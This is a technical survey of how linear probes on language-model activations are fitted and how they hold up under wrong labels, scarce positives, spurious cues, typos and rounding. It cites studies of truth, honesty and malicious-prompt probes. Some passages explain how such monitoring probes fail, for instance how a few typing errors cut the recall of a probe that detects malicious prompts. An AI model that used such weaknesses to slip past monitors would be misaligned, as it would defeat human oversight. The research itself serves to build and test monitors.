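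Huber loss is squared for small residuals and linear beyond a chosen threshold, which caps the residual part of each example's pull on the fit. It helps when ordinary examples greatly outnumber the outliers. With 100 copies of each of the four original points and one mislabelled pair at a distance of 50, the least-squares weight falls from 1 to 0.06, while Huber loss with a threshold of 1 keeps it at 0.75. But Huber loss does not limit the activation part of the pull, so no threshold corrects the reversed six-point fit. It also has no closed-form solution and requires choosing a threshold.

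Other losses limit the penalty for any one example. Ghosh, Manwani and Sastry (2014) prove in *Making Risk Minimization Tolerant to Label Noise* that the sigmoid and ramp losses, which level off for badly wrong scores, tolerate uniform noise. With suitable settings, these losses also tolerate example-dependent noise if the clean classes are separable. However, they are not convex, so the fit can settle in a poor local minimum. For the mislabelled six-point set, the total sigmoid loss approaches 2 as the weight grows in the correct direction, but a downhill search from zero moves in the wrong direction and stops at a weight of about −0.4, where the loss is 2.63.

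Trimming removes suspicious examples before or during the fit. Removing those with the longest activations or the highest leverage works on both six-point sets. Removing those with the largest residuals would discard all four correct points from the mislabelled set. Trimming can also remove rare but genuine examples, such as the few lies of an unusual kind. Konrad and Kuschnig offer a test of whether a group of examples has more influence on the fit than random sampling would produce. Their test needs an approximate search for the most influential group, and its unpenalised version requires $X^\top X$ to stay invertible after the group is deleted.

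A ridge penalty limits the size of the weights but not the influence of wrong labels. On the mislabelled set, the first weight is $-6/(54+\lambda)$, which is negative for every $\lambda$. For the correctly labelled outliers, the probe's direction turns from 20.5 degrees on one side of the correct direction towards 55 degrees on the other as the penalty grows. It is correct at $\lambda=16$, but above $\lambda=196$ the probe no longer ranks the four original points perfectly. Cross-validation can help find a good $\lambda$ if most of the held-out labels are right.

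Relabelling examples with high residuals relies on the first fit being roughly correct. On the mislabelled set, it would flip all four correct labels and then fit the reversed concept even more closely. If the probe fits its training data exactly, every residual is zero, so the researcher needs to score each example with probes that were not trained on it. Ghosh and colleagues warn that such heuristics can mistake correct examples for wrong ones and so increase the overall noise, and that deleting suspected examples may remove information about the class boundary. It is safer to use residuals and leverage to choose which texts a person should check again.

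## Experiments comparing fitting rules on the same activations

Few published comparisons include a plain least-squares probe. In most of them, the most similar method is LDA, which gives the same direction as an unpenalised least-squares probe when there are enough examples to invert the within-class scatter. LDA results therefore apply to least squares under that condition, but extending logistic probe results to least squares requires a separate argument.

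### Truth probes on Llama-2

In 2023, *The Geometry of Truth* compared logistic regression, difference in means and contrast-consistent search (CCS) as ways to fit truth probes, using Llama-2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. CCS takes pairs of statements with opposite truth values and, without using truth labels, looks for a direction along which the two statements in each pair lie far apart. The study trained probes on one set of true and false statements and tested them on others. The training statements followed fixed templates, such as "The city of [city] is in [country]". The test sets included Spanish translations, number comparisons and about 32,000 factual claims from earlier research.

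Difference in means transferred worse than the other two rules on the 7-billion-parameter model, but about as well as they did on the larger models. A possible reason is that the smaller model's activations for number comparisons cluster by surface features, such as whether the word "eighty" occurs, rather than by truth. A high-variance feature like this covaries with the label by chance, and difference in means does not correct for it.

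The choice of training data affected accuracy under every rule. Average accuracy on other datasets rose when the training set included both statements and their opposites, such as number comparisons using "larger than" and "smaller than". On the two larger models, probes trained on these comparisons exceeded 95% accuracy on Spanish translations under every rule.

The study also trained probes to distinguish likely text from unlikely text. These did worse than chance on some datasets where true statements tend to be improbable. For negated translations, truth has a correlation of −0.89 with the log probability assigned by the 70-billion-parameter model. The truth probes must therefore detect something other than probability.

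The study applied the covariance correction (LDA) only to the probe's own dataset, so it does not show whether the correction helps or hurts transfer.

### About 1,500 probes on one chat model

A 2024 comparison tested LDA on new datasets, using about 1,500 probes trained on Llama-2-13b-chat activations, one for each combination of eight fitting rules, 18 datasets and ten layers. Each probe was trained on 400 questions. The comparison measured "recovered accuracy", a probe's accuracy on a new dataset as a share of the accuracy that a probe trained directly on that dataset could reach. For most datasets, accuracy measured only whether the probe scored a correct answer above an incorrect one, so it didn't depend on a threshold.

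From layer 13 onwards, 36% of the probes recovered more than 80% of the accuracy. The best of the 1,500 probes recovered 92.8% on average. It was a difference-in-means probe from layer 21, trained on encyclopedia entries sorted by topic. This is weak evidence for difference-in-means as a fitting rule, because the probe was the best of so many and others with different rules, layers and training sets came close.

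LDA transferred so badly that the researcher suspected a bug, but the code called scikit-learn. LDA did better than difference in means on held-out questions from the dataset it was fitted on. One of the two researchers behind the earlier truth study replied that they had seen the same pattern.

This result is limited evidence about least squares. Activations in this model have 5,120 dimensions, and 400 questions with one true and one false answer each give at most 800 examples, so the within-class scatter $S$ has no inverse. Scikit-learn's default LDA solver then ignores every direction in which the training examples have no within-class scatter. The minimum-norm least-squares probe uses only those directions, because it fits the labels exactly. If every coordinate has the same within-class variance, the two probes' weight vectors are perpendicular. If the study used the default solver,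 its LDA probes were very different from least-squares probes fitted to the same activations.

### Separating truth from negation

Transfer between plain and negated statements is a hard case because another feature can change sides. Let $y$ be the truth label (±1) and $p$ the polarity, +1 for a plain statement and −1 for a negated one. Suppose the activation is

$$a=y\,\theta_t+y\,p\,\theta_f+\varepsilon$$

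where $\theta_t$ is a general truth direction, $\theta_f$ is a direction that reverses under negation, and $\varepsilon$ is noise of equal variance in every direction. On plain statements alone, difference in means and least squares both give $\theta_t+\theta_f$. Applied to negated statements, this direction scores them at $y(\lVert\theta_t\rVert^2-\lVert\theta_f\rVert^2)$ on average. If $\theta_f$ is the longer vector, the probe calls true statements false and false ones true. No fitting rule can avoid this, because the plain statements contain nothing that distinguishes the two directions.

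*Truth is Universal* (2024) introduces TTPD, short for "training of truth and polarity direction". The method learns a general truth direction from affirmative and negated statements, and uses logistic regression to learn a second direction that points from negated to affirmative statements. It then projects each activation onto both directions and fits a logistic classifier to the two resulting numbers. The final score is still a weighted sum of the activation's coordinates, so TTPD is a linear probe, but its weight vector must lie in the plane spanned by the two directions. The paper compares TTPD with logistic regression, CCS and difference in means on unseen topics, unseen types of statement and real-world lies.

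The general truth direction comes from least squares, but published descriptions differ on whether the regression predicts activations from labels or labels from activations. The original method predicts the activation from $y$ and $yp$. With equal numbers of all four kinds of statement, the coefficient on $y$ is a quarter of the sum of the differences in means for plain and negated statements. In the model above, the $\theta_f$ terms cancel and leave exactly $\theta_t$. A difference-in-means probe trained on the same balanced mixture would have the same direction.

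*The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) also runs TTPD, but writes the step as the forward regression, $(X^\top X)^{-1}X^\top y$. That direction tilts away from $\theta_f$ unless $\theta_t$ and $\theta_f$ are perpendicular. Results for "TTPD" from different papers may therefore concern different probes, and only the forward version contains a least-squares probe in the sense of a vector fitted to predict labels.

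### Models that err when "Bob" appears

A probe used for monitoring has to keep working when the model's output is wrong. To test this, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, fine-tuned each of their models to answer correctly when the name "Alice" appears in the prompt and to make a systematic error when "Bob" appears. In the addition task, for example, the model accepts a sum in a Bob prompt if its first digit is one too high. The researchers trained probes on Alice prompts and tested them on Bob prompts. A probe that tracks the truth should still give the correct answer on Bob prompts, while one that tracks the model's output should reproduce the error.

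The first version of the paper used only addition problems and favoured difference in means. The best difference-in-means probe reached an AUROC of 0.81 when trained on Alice's easy problems and tested on Bob's hard ones, compared with 0.89 for the models' own answers to Alice's hard problems. A later version used 96 quirky models, built from 12 datasets and eight base models, and favoured logistic regression on contrast pairs. A contrast pair is two copies of a prompt, one followed by the true answer and the other by the false answer, and the probe takes their concatenated activations as input.

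The later version reports the share of a performance gap that each probe recovers. A probe for Bob's answers on Bob's prompts sets the floor, and a probe for correct answers on Alice's prompts sets the ceiling. Logistic regression on contrast pairs recovered 89% of the gap when trained on Alice's prompts and tested on Bob's, and 75% when trained on Alice's easy questions and tested on Bob's hard ones.

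The method that won in the later version was also in the first comparison, which used different data. The last two columns of the table are simple averages of the paper's results for individual datasets. They exclude two datasets whose floor and ceiling are so close that the recovered share is mostly noise.

| Fitting rule and input | Alice to Bob, all datasets | Alice easy to Bob hard, all datasets | Same test, five arithmetic datasets | Same test, four other datasets |
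|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic, last token | 0.81 | 0.68 | 0.64 | 0.75 |
| Difference in means, last token | 0.76 | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.64 |
| LDA, last token | 0.73 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.63 |
| Logistic, contrast pairs | 0.89 | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.78 |
| Difference in means, contrast pairs | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.79 | 0.65 |

On addition, the task that produced the original ranking, difference in means still beats logistic regression in the later version, by 0.87 to 0.74 on the last token and 0.87 to 0.81 on contrast pairs. For probes on the last token, difference in means leads on all five arithmetic datasets, while logistic regression leads on the other four, which cover hemispheres, science questions, sentiment and whether one sentence implies another.

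Contrast pairs also raise every score when the fitting rule stays the same. When only the name changes, switching from the last token to contrast pairs adds 0.08 for logistic regression and 0.09 for difference in means, while switching between the two rules on the same input changes the score by only 0.04 or 0.05. Contrast pairs therefore account for more of the later version's headline result than logistic regression does. But they require a question with two candidate answers, which a monitor reading free-form text doesn't have.

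The results also depend on the layer. In the first version, supervised probes in the middle layers reliably tracked the truth on Bob's prompts, but probes in later layers often matched Bob's answers instead, even if they had scored well on Alice's prompts. Mallen and colleagues therefore chose the earliest layer whose AUROC margin over chance on familiar data was at least 95% of the best layer's. A different choice of layer could change the ranking of the fitting rules.

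### How much a tuned penalty matters

AxBench (Wu and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark that uses Google's Gemma 2 models, ranked difference in means among the best methods for detecting concepts in text. *RAPTOR* (Gao, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reached a result less favourable to that method. Its probe, also called RAPTOR, is a logistic probe with a ridge penalty whose strength is tuned on a validation set for each model, layer and concept. The comparison covers six datasets and six instruction-tuned models from the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families, with 3 to 70 billion parameters. Each probe is trained and tested on examples from the same dataset, so the study does not measure transfer to other datasets.

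The table gives test accuracy in percent at the layer with the best validation accuracy, averaged over the six models. The untuned probe has the same form as RAPTOR, but its penalty is fixed at the default for scikit-learn's logistic regression.

| Dataset | Difference in means | Untuned logistic | Tuned logistic (RAPTOR) |
|---|---|---|---|
| City locations | 98.8 | 99.4 | 99.3 |
| Sentiment | 91.0 | 92.9 | 94.2 |
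| Sarcasm | 86.7 | 91.7 | 92.7 |
| Factual recall | 79.8 | 80.0 | 84.3 |
| Hate speech | 70.0 | 70.2 | 76.1 |
| Assorted claims | 69.9 | 67.1 | 73.4 |

Tuning the logistic probe's penalty makes no difference on city locations, where every method is close to perfect. It adds about six points on hate speech and assorted claims, the two datasets where every probe scores lowest. On assorted claims, difference in means beats the untuned logistic probe on all six models but loses to the tuned one on all six. A researcher who tested only scikit-learn's default settings would wrongly conclude that difference in means beats logistic probes in general. The quirky-model study also used a fixed penalty for logistic regression, which may explain part of difference in means' lead on arithmetic.

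Difference in means had two other disadvantages in this comparison. Its threshold was the midpoint between the class averages, and accuracy, unlike AUROC, depends on the threshold. It also used raw activations, whereas the logistic probes first standardised every coordinate. Comparing AUROC on identically scaled activations would have isolated the effect of the direction.

Gao and colleagues also measured how much each direction depends on the training examples. They refitted each probe 20 times, leaving out a random 20% of the data each time, and calculated the average absolute cosine between the resulting directions. The median over 18 combinations of model and dataset was 0.90 for RAPTOR and 0.81 for the untuned probe. Difference in means was more stable than either, as expected of a method that only takes averages. Stability is useful if a researcher wants to reuse the direction, but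 it doesn't guarantee that the direction is correct, since a probe that always returned the same arbitrary vector would score 1.

None of the probes in this comparison used least squares, but a ridge-penalised least-squares probe would probably benefit from tuning in the same way. As the penalty grows, the directions of both logistic and ridge probes approach the difference in means of the activations they were given. Tuning the penalty on validation data therefore adjusts how much either probe relies on the estimated covariance. The two may not reach the same accuracy, particularly if some activations lie far from the rest.

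RAPTOR, the tuned linear probe, performed about as well as xRFM, a more elaborate method based on recursive feature machines. Averaged over the 36 combinations of model and dataset, RAPTOR reached 86.6% at the selected layer and xRFM reached 86.4%.

### Whitening against spurious correlations

A spurious correlation is a link between the label and another attribute that holds in the training data but fails elsewhere. Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2026), in *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes*, argue that ordinary logistic probes rely too readily on such attributes when they have high variance. A ridge penalty shrinks the weights least along high-variance directions, and the maximum-margin rule is similarly biased toward these directions because it also keeps the weight vector short. Whitening removes this bias by giving every direction unit variance.

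The paper illustrates the effect with artificial data. One coordinate is the label plus a little noise. A second coordinate has five times the scale and follows an attribute that agrees with the label in 90% of the training examples but only half of the test examples. All other coordinates are noise. An ordinary logistic probe relies heavily on the attribute, while a probe fitted after whitening classifies almost all test examples correctly if there are fewer noise coordinates than training examples.

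A step in the paper's proof connects this to least squares. With more dimensions than examples and balanced labels, whitening with the sample covariance leaves all training examples equally far from one another. Every example then lies on the edge of the margin, and the maximum-margin weights, converted back to the original coordinates, are

$$w=X^\top(XX^\top)^{\dagger}y$$

where $\dagger$ marks the pseudo-inverse, which inverts the matrix only where it can be inverted. This is the minimum-norm least-squares probe for the original activations. An unpenalised logistic probe on whitened activations thus has the same direction as a least-squares probe that skips the whitening step. For the artificial data, the paper's formula puts the limiting weights at about 0.97 on the correct coordinate and 0.004 on the attribute. These are also the weights that least squares would give the two coordinates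 with unlimited data.

In this example, the difference-in-means probe misclassifies practically every input whose attribute contradicts its label. The probe's weights on the two coordinates are proportional to 1 and 4, and the second coordinate, which carries the attribute, also has five times the scale of the first. The attribute therefore contributes 20 times as much to the score as the correct coordinate does.

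The paper also tests whitening on three standard benchmarks, measuring worst-group accuracy, which is the probe's accuracy on the combination of label and attribute where it performs worst. In Waterbirds, the label is whether a photograph shows a waterbird or a landbird, and the attribute is the background, which usually matches the bird. Of the 4,795 training images, only 56 show waterbirds on land and 184 show landbirds on water. In CelebA, the label is blond hair and the attribute is gender. In MultiNLI, the label is the logical relation between two sentences and the attribute is the presence of a negation word in the second.

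All the probes were logistic with a tuned ridge penalty, fitted to last-layer activations from a network already fine-tuned for the task. On Waterbirds, whitening raised worst-group accuracy by 13.5 percentage points over untreated activations and by 23.6 points over standardised ones. Standardising alone, as RAPTOR does, therefore lowered accuracy by about 10 points compared with leaving the activations untreated. Whitening also brought a significant improvement on CelebA. On MultiNLI, the only language benchmark of the three, the difference was not statistically significant. Holstege and colleagues suggest that negation words may not be a high-variance feature, and that a classifier may need them to recognise when one sentence implies another. They found similar results with newer networks, except that standardising did about as well as whitening on CelebA.

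### Why correcting for covariance helps in one case and hurts in another

Whitening and LDA both use the inverse covariance, but whitening helped on two image benchmarks while LDA lowered transfer in the truth experiments. The studies differ in sample size, how they estimate the covariance, and what changes between the training and test data.

The experiments differ widely in the number of training examples per dimension. Waterbirds, whose image features have 2,048 dimensions, has 2.3 per dimension and CelebA has about 79, while the 2024 truth study had at most 0.16. With so few examples, the sample covariance poorly estimates how activations vary in new texts, even texts from the same source. This cannot be the whole explanation, because errors in the estimated covariance also harm predictions for held-out examples from the training dataset, where LDA beat difference in means.

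The quirky models offer a partial check, because their probes had up to 4,000 training examples. The gap between LDA and difference in means was smaller than the 2024 study might suggest, at 0.03 when only the name changed and 0.09 when the questions also became harder. But three of the eight base models have a width of 4,096, so training on 4,000 examples puts their probes close to the double-descent peak, where an unshrunk LDA probe would perform worst. These results therefore do not show how LDA would transfer with ample data.

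Shrinkage could account for some of the difference. Holstege and colleagues shrink the covariance before whitening. On their artificial data, this matters most when the number of examples matches the number of noise coordinates, because whitening with the unshrunk covariance then performs poorly, for the same reason that an unpenalised probe does. On the three benchmarks, the shrunk and unshrunk versions did not differ significantly. This is good evidence that shrinkage did not produce the gains on the image data, but it is weak evidence about the truth probes, which had far fewer examples per dimension.

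The explanation that best fits the results is the kind of change between training and test data. In the artificial data, each combination of label and attribute has the same distribution in training and testing, and only the proportions of the combinations change. Waterbirds is similar. Its test set contains more waterbirds on land, but they look much the same as those in the training set. The training data also include some examples in which the attribute contradicts the label, so a fit that accounts for covariance can learn that the background is unreliable.

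The data change in a different way when a truth probe trained on city locations is tested on number comparisons. Statements built from one template hardly vary in length, grammar or topic, so activations vary little along the directions that encode these properties. The inverse covariance allows large weights on these directions, which has little effect on the scores as long as new statements use the same template. With a different template, variation along these directions may be large enough to dominate the scores. This would explain why LDA can do better than difference in means on the dataset it was trained on and worse on others, much as in the earlier example where a correlation between two coordinates changes sign.

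The quirky-model results are consistent with this explanation but don't prove it. Going from Alice's easy questions to Bob's hard ones is a bigger change than swapping the name alone. On the last token, it lowers the recovered share by 0.13 for both LDA and logistic regression, but by only 0.07 for difference in means. With contrast pairs, however, the drop is almost the same for logistic regression (0.14) and difference in means (0.13). Training only on easy questions may also leave fewer examples for some datasets, which would hurt LDA for a different reason.

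A ridge-penalised least-squares probe could separate these explanations, because increasing $\lambda$ moves its direction from the Fisher direction to the difference in means. A researcher would fit probes across the full range of penalties to one truth dataset at several sample sizes, then measure AUROC on held-out statements and on other datasets. If a shortage of examples is the main problem, the best penalty for other datasets should approach the best penalty for held-out statements as the sample grows. If the covariance changes between datasets, the best penalty for other datasets should remain larger even with tens of thousands of training statements.

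## Experiments with wrong labels, few positives and disturbed inputs

Most comparisons of fitting rules use clean test texts and trusted labels. In other experiments, researchers deliberately corrupt the labels, keep only a handful of positive examples, or disturb the activations at test time.

### Flipping labels on 113 datasets

Kantamneni and colleagues collected 113 two-class datasets, on questions such as whether a sentence is grammatical or whether a headline ran on the front page. They ran each text through Gemma-2-9B and saved the last token's activation at layer 20. Before fitting the probes, they flipped from 0 to 50% of the training labels at random, in steps of 5 percentage points. They left the test labels unchanged, so AUROC measured how well a probe had learned the original concept.

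The experiment compared two logistic probes. The first used the raw activations and a ridge penalty. The second used features from a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a separate network that represents each activation as a combination of a few features out of many thousands. This probe used only the 128 features whose averages differed most between the classes in the training data, with a penalty that sets many weights to exactly zero.

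There was good reason to expect wrong labels to affect the SAE probe less than the raw probe. Setting aside a fifth of the 1,024 labelled texts for validation leaves 819 for training. The raw probe has 3,584 weights, so it can separate these texts under any labelling, including one with errors, but the SAE probe usually can't because it has only 128 weights.

On average, though, the SAE probe did not meaningfully improve on the raw probe at any noise level. It beat the raw probe on many individual datasets, but the noise level had little effect on how often. The overall result was the same for Llama-3.1-8B. Perhaps the tuned ridge penalty already protects the raw probe well enough, or the information lost by the SAE cancels the benefit of its smaller feature set. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

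Goodfire's *Rakuten SAE Probes for PII Detection* is more favourable to SAE probes, reporting that they beat other methods under label noise. Goodfire, an interpretability company, built probes that detect personal information for the online retailer Rakuten. Because the company is reporting on its own product for one task, this is weaker evidence than an average over 113 datasets.

Kantamneni and colleagues plot the decline in AUROC as curves and heat maps without stating values in the text. Theory gives a rough idea of the shape to expect. Suppose the activations are Gaussian with equal variance in all $d$ directions, the classes are balanced, and their averages lie $D$ standard deviations apart. For a difference-in-means probe fitted to $n$ texts with a share $\eta$ of wrong labels,

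$$\text{AUROC}\approx\Phi\!\left(\frac{(1-2\eta)D^2}{\sqrt{2\left[(1-2\eta)^2D^2+4d/n\right]}}\right)$$

The wrong labels shrink the true difference in means by $1-2\eta$, while the sampling noise, $4d/n$ in total, stays the same. With $d=3{,}584$ and $n=819$, the formula gives these values:

| Wrong labels | AUROC, $D=3$ | AUROC, $D=5$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.89 | 0.997 |
| 10% | 0.85 | 0.99 |
| 20% | 0.80 | 0.98 |
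| 30% | 0.72 | 0.94 |
| 40% | 0.62 | 0.79 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.50 |

AUROC for an easy concept barely falls until about a quarter of the labels are wrong, then drops steeply, while AUROC for a harder concept falls from the start. Every curve has to end near 0.5, because once half the labels in each class are flipped, the recorded labels carry no information about the true ones.

### Why wrong validation labels spoil the choice of method

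In their other experiments, Kantamneni and colleagues chose from several methods the one with the highest validation AUROC for each dataset, then checked whether adding SAE probes to the candidates raised the test AUROC. With flipped labels, they instead compared one raw probe with one SAE probe directly, because the validation labels were corrupted too and choosing by validation AUROC would have been arbitrary.

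Uniform label noise shrinks every method's AUROC excess over 0.5 by the same factor, so with unlimited validation texts the best method would still rank first. With a small validation set, sampling error can hide the difference between methods. Suppose two probes have true AUROCs of 0.95 and 0.92, and the validation set holds 205 texts. With correct labels, the expected gap is 0.03 and each measurement has a standard error of about 0.02. With 30% wrong labels, the gap shrinks to 0.012 and the standard error rises to about 0.04, so picking the probe with the higher score is little better than chance. Scoring both probes on the same texts cancels part of the error but does not restore the gap. Choosing a penalty strength by validation AUROC has the same problem.

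The project's lead researchers describe a related mistake in a post, *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*. When they compared each method's best test AUROC, SAE probes seemed to win on some "very noisy datasets", a term the post doesn't define. When they instead selected methods by validation AUROC, they could not reliably tell which one would do better, and they concluded that the early wins were probably chance. A researcher who can check only a few hundred labels by hand has good reason to start with the validation texts.

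### Errors that were already in the labels

Some of the original labels in CoLA, one of the 113 datasets, are doubtful. CoLA is an established collection of English sentences, each marked as grammatical or not. Kantamneni and colleagues noticed an SAE feature that was active on ungrammatical text, and looked at sentences labelled grammatical on which it was active. Most of them were in fact ungrammatical. Listing the ordinary logistic probe's most confident disagreements with the labels exposed the same problem. The probe gave "Rub the cloth on the baby torn", which CoLA labels grammatical, a 93% probability of being ungrammatical.

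To estimate how common such errors are, they had three language models judge 1,000 random sentences and took the majority vote as the clean label. The vote disagreed with CoLA on 25% of the sentences. CoLA's creators had found 13% disagreement using the pooled judgments of native speakers, so some of the 25% may come from the language models making mistakes or applying stricter standards.

They then trained three classifiers on the original labels: the raw logistic probe, the 128-feature SAE probe, and the single grammar feature. All three were about equally accurate on held-out sentences with clean labels. On the held-out sentences where the vote contradicted CoLA, the single feature did best and the raw probe worst, by a considerable margin. This second result is less impressive than it looks, because with only two possible labels, a classifier is right on those sentences exactly when it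 contradicts CoLA, and random guessing would get half of them right.

The gap shows that the label errors depend partly on the sentence. If they were random, a classifier would be about as accurate on the mislabelled held-out sentences as on the others, and three classifiers with equal overall accuracy would score about the same as each other on each group. Instead, the raw probe reproduced many of CoLA's disputed labels on sentences it wasn't trained on. Such example-dependent noise can change a probe's direction even with unlimited data, and random flips don't simulate it.

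A probe can also learn an irrelevant cue from correctly labelled data. In a dataset of human and ChatGPT text, the AI text more often ended in a full stop and the human text in a space. Kantamneni and colleagues discovered this difference through an SAE feature that responded mainly to punctuation and reached an AUROC of 0.82 by itself. They later confirmed the problem without SAEs by running the logistic probe over 2.8 million tokens of unrelated text, where it scored punctuation highest. In a set of news articles, another SAE feature identified three of the topics with an AUROC of about 0.99, apparently from the length of the text. It is therefore useful to check the texts that a probe scores highest, even when nobody doubts the labels.

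### Least squares has not had this test

Nobody appears to have published a test of how flipped labels affect a least-squares, ridge or LDA probe on language-model activations, and none of the experiments above added outliers to the training data. The theory of how wrong labels and outliers change a least-squares fit therefore remains untested on these activations.

*Investigating Why Contrastive Learning Benefits Robustness Against Label Noise* (2022), the nearest match, analyses a ridge-penalised least-squares classifier fitted to noisy labels. The classifier's inputs come from contrastive learning, which trains a network to give similar representations to altered copies of the same input. Language models learn by predicting text, so their activations may lack the structure the analysis relies on.

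The logistic results make it plausible that a tuned ridge probe would decline at a similar rate under random label flips, since logistic and ridge probes approach the same direction with ample data under Li and Duan's conditions, or with a strong penalty. This argument does not extend to mislabelled outliers, which affect the fit much more under squared loss. The AUROC curves also don't measure errors in the threshold, which class-dependent label errors would shift.

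The missing experiment would be cheap, because each new draw of flipped labels requires only a new $X^\top y$.

Flipping labels at random is also mild compared with choosing which ones to flip. *Relabeling Minimal Training Subset to Flip a Prediction* (2023) searches for the smallest set of training labels whose change would reverse a classifier's prediction on a given text. The text classifiers it tested lost no noticeable accuracy with up to 30% of labels flipped at random. But for many test texts, relabelling less than 2% of the training examples would have reversed the prediction.

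For a least-squares probe, one can find this smallest set exactly. The score of a new activation $a$ is a weighted sum of the training labels:

$$s(a)=\sum_i c_i\,y_i,\qquad c_i=\frac1n+(a-\bar a)^\top(X^\top X+\lambda I)^{-1}x_i$$

Here $x_i$ is the centred activation of training text $i$, and the labels are ±1. Flipping label $i$ lowers the score by $2c_iy_i$, and the effects of several flips add up. A researcher can therefore find the fewest flips that reverse a positive verdict by sorting the training texts by $c_iy_i$, largest first, and flipping labels in that order until the score falls below zero. A logistic probe's score is not a fixed weighted sum of its labels, so the same search needs approximations or repeated fits. The researcher could also use the sorted list to decide which labels to check before trusting the verdict.

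When texts come in pairs, swapping the labels within a pair does not affect some methods. *Model Editing as a Robust and Denoised variant of DPO* (2024) looks for directions related to toxic language. It takes the difference $t_i$ between the toxic and the non-toxic activation of each pair, removes the component along the average activation, and keeps the directions in which these differences are largest. These directions depend on the sum of $t_it_i^\top$, which stays the same when swapped labels turn $t_i$ into $-t_i$. The difference in means is the average of the $t_i$, so swapped labels shrink it. However, the directions found by the paper's method have no sign, so someone still has to work out which end is toxic. They also have to check whether the largest difference within pairs has anything to do with toxicity.

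### Training with one to ten positive examples

Verified cases of serious misbehaviour may be so rare that a researcher has only a few positives and thousands of negatives. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2025), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, simulated this with two tasks. For spam, they trained probes on Gemma-2-9B's activations on emails, with 1,750 negatives. For honesty, they used Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct's answers to questions that pressure it to contradict its own beliefs, with 340 negatives. They repeated each fit with ten random draws of the data and tested on equal numbers of positives and negatives. Their linear probes were logistic regressions with a fixed ridge penalty, because a researcher with only three positives can't set any aside for validation.

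With one to ten positives, using all the negatives instead of an equal number of negatives and positives raised AUROC by an average of 0.045 on spam and 0.055 on honesty. Recall at a 1% false positive rate rose by 9.3 and 3.4 percentage points, respectively. With 50 to 150 positives, the AUROC gain almost disappeared (0.000 and 0.007). These figures are averages over the five best-scoring probes, drawn from linear, SAE-based, attention and similarity probes, so they do not show the effect on linear probes alone. When Tyagi and Heimersheim applied the spam probes to text messages, the extra negatives lowered recall by 3.1 points with few positives and by 5.9 points with many.

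The same Gaussian model shows why extra negatives help most when positives are scarce. With $k$ examples per class, the sampling noise in the difference in means totals $2d/k$. Unlimited negatives halve this to $d/k$, as doubling both classes would. For $D=10$ and a width of 3,584, this halving raises the expected AUROC from 0.80 to 0.88 with one positive, but only from 0.993 to 0.9995 with ten. A ridge-penalised least-squares probe should also benefit, because its direction, $(S+\lambda I)^{-1}\delta$, depends on both the mean and the scatter of the negatives. Tyagi and Heimersheim left LDA and difference-in-means probes to future work.

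The main text gives no minimum number of positives, and it reports average results rather than how much they vary between draws. The variation is modest in the Gaussian model, where about two-thirds of draws with one positive give an AUROC between 0.85 and 0.90. Real positives come in distinct kinds, so one unusual example could do far more harm. A researcher with three verified cases has only one draw, and its result could be much worse than the average.

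Wrong labels also matter more when there are few positives. The logistic probes weight the two classes equally, so with 10 positives and 1,750 negatives, each positive counts 175 times as much as a negative. If one of the ten positives is really a negative, the expected difference in means shrinks by 10%, whereas ten unnoticed positives among the negatives shrink it by only 0.6%.

Tyagi and Heimersheim also had a language model write additional spam. Doubling the positives this way improved the five best probes by 0.026 AUROC on average, roughly as much as doubling the number of real examples. Performance got worse at ten or twenty times the original number of positives, possibly because the probes learned the style of the generated emails. Larger Qwen3 models generally needed fewer positives, though not at every step up in size.

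### Typos

A probe trained on clean text can fail on text with typing errors. In *Latent Undertow*, David, Fomin and LeVi (2026) trained a linear classifier by gradient descent to recognise malicious prompts, using about 168,000 prompts from 29 datasets. Its input was Llama-3.1-8B's activation at the end of the user's message. They added an average of 3.3 ordinary typing errors to each test prompt, mostly near the end. These included hitting a neighbouring key, misplacing a capital, and typing a full stop instead of a question mark.

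AUROC fell only slightly, from 0.998 to 0.9925, but recall on malicious prompts at a 1% false positive rate fell from 97.4% to 85.4%. David and colleagues found that resetting the threshold could not restore both the original recall and the original false positive rate.

The effect of a typing error depends on how close it is to the token the probe reads. A neighbouring-key typo rotated the activation at the affected token by 43 to 56 degrees without changing its length much. About ten tokens later, less than 15% of that rotation remained. Replacing a final question mark with a full stop rotated the activation at the probe's token by 7.9 degrees, while two unrelated prompts differ there by 34.6 degrees on average.

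Reading the activation at a later token recovers most of the recall lost on misspelled prompts. David and colleagues copied the model's cached computation, appended a short fixed text after the user's message in the copy, and read the activation there, which leaves the reply to the user unchanged. This reduced the loss in recall from 12.0 points to 0.6. Training the probe on misspelled prompts left a loss of 3.7 points.

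Averaging over tokens works well for slips near the end of the message, but less well when half the words contain a typo:

| Probe | Loss of recall, slips near the end | Loss of recall, typo in every second word |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, end of message | 12.0 points | 6.9 points |
| Linear, average of last 16 tokens | 0.9 points | 4.5 points |
| Small neural network, average over all tokens | 0.3 points | 16.8 points |

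New kinds of prompt worsened the overall ranking more than typos did. When David and colleagues held out whole datasets and added no typos, AUROC across five types of probe fell from 0.998 to between 0.81 and 0.92.

Disturbing an input changes a linear probe's score by $w^\top(a'-a)$, where $a$ is the original activation and $a'$ the disturbed one, however $w$ was fitted. Typos can therefore change the scores of least-squares probes too. An unpenalised probe can put large weights on directions that hardly varied in the clean training text, so it may be especially vulnerable if typos move activations along those directions. A ridge penalty should help, but this prediction is also untested.

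### Rounding errors

The same text can produce different activations because computers round intermediate results. The number of prompts a graphics processor handles together, called the batch size, can alter the order in which it adds numbers and therefore how the results are rounded. In *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, Khatri (2026) measured the effect on 768 logistic and neural-network probes for sentiment and spam. Khatri trained each probe with one batch size and number format and tested it with others, using models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families.

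When the probes read the last token of the prompt, accuracy changed by at most 0.47 percentage points, and 0.076% of verdicts changed. When only the batch size varied and the calculations used 32-bit numbers, none of 201,960 verdicts changed.

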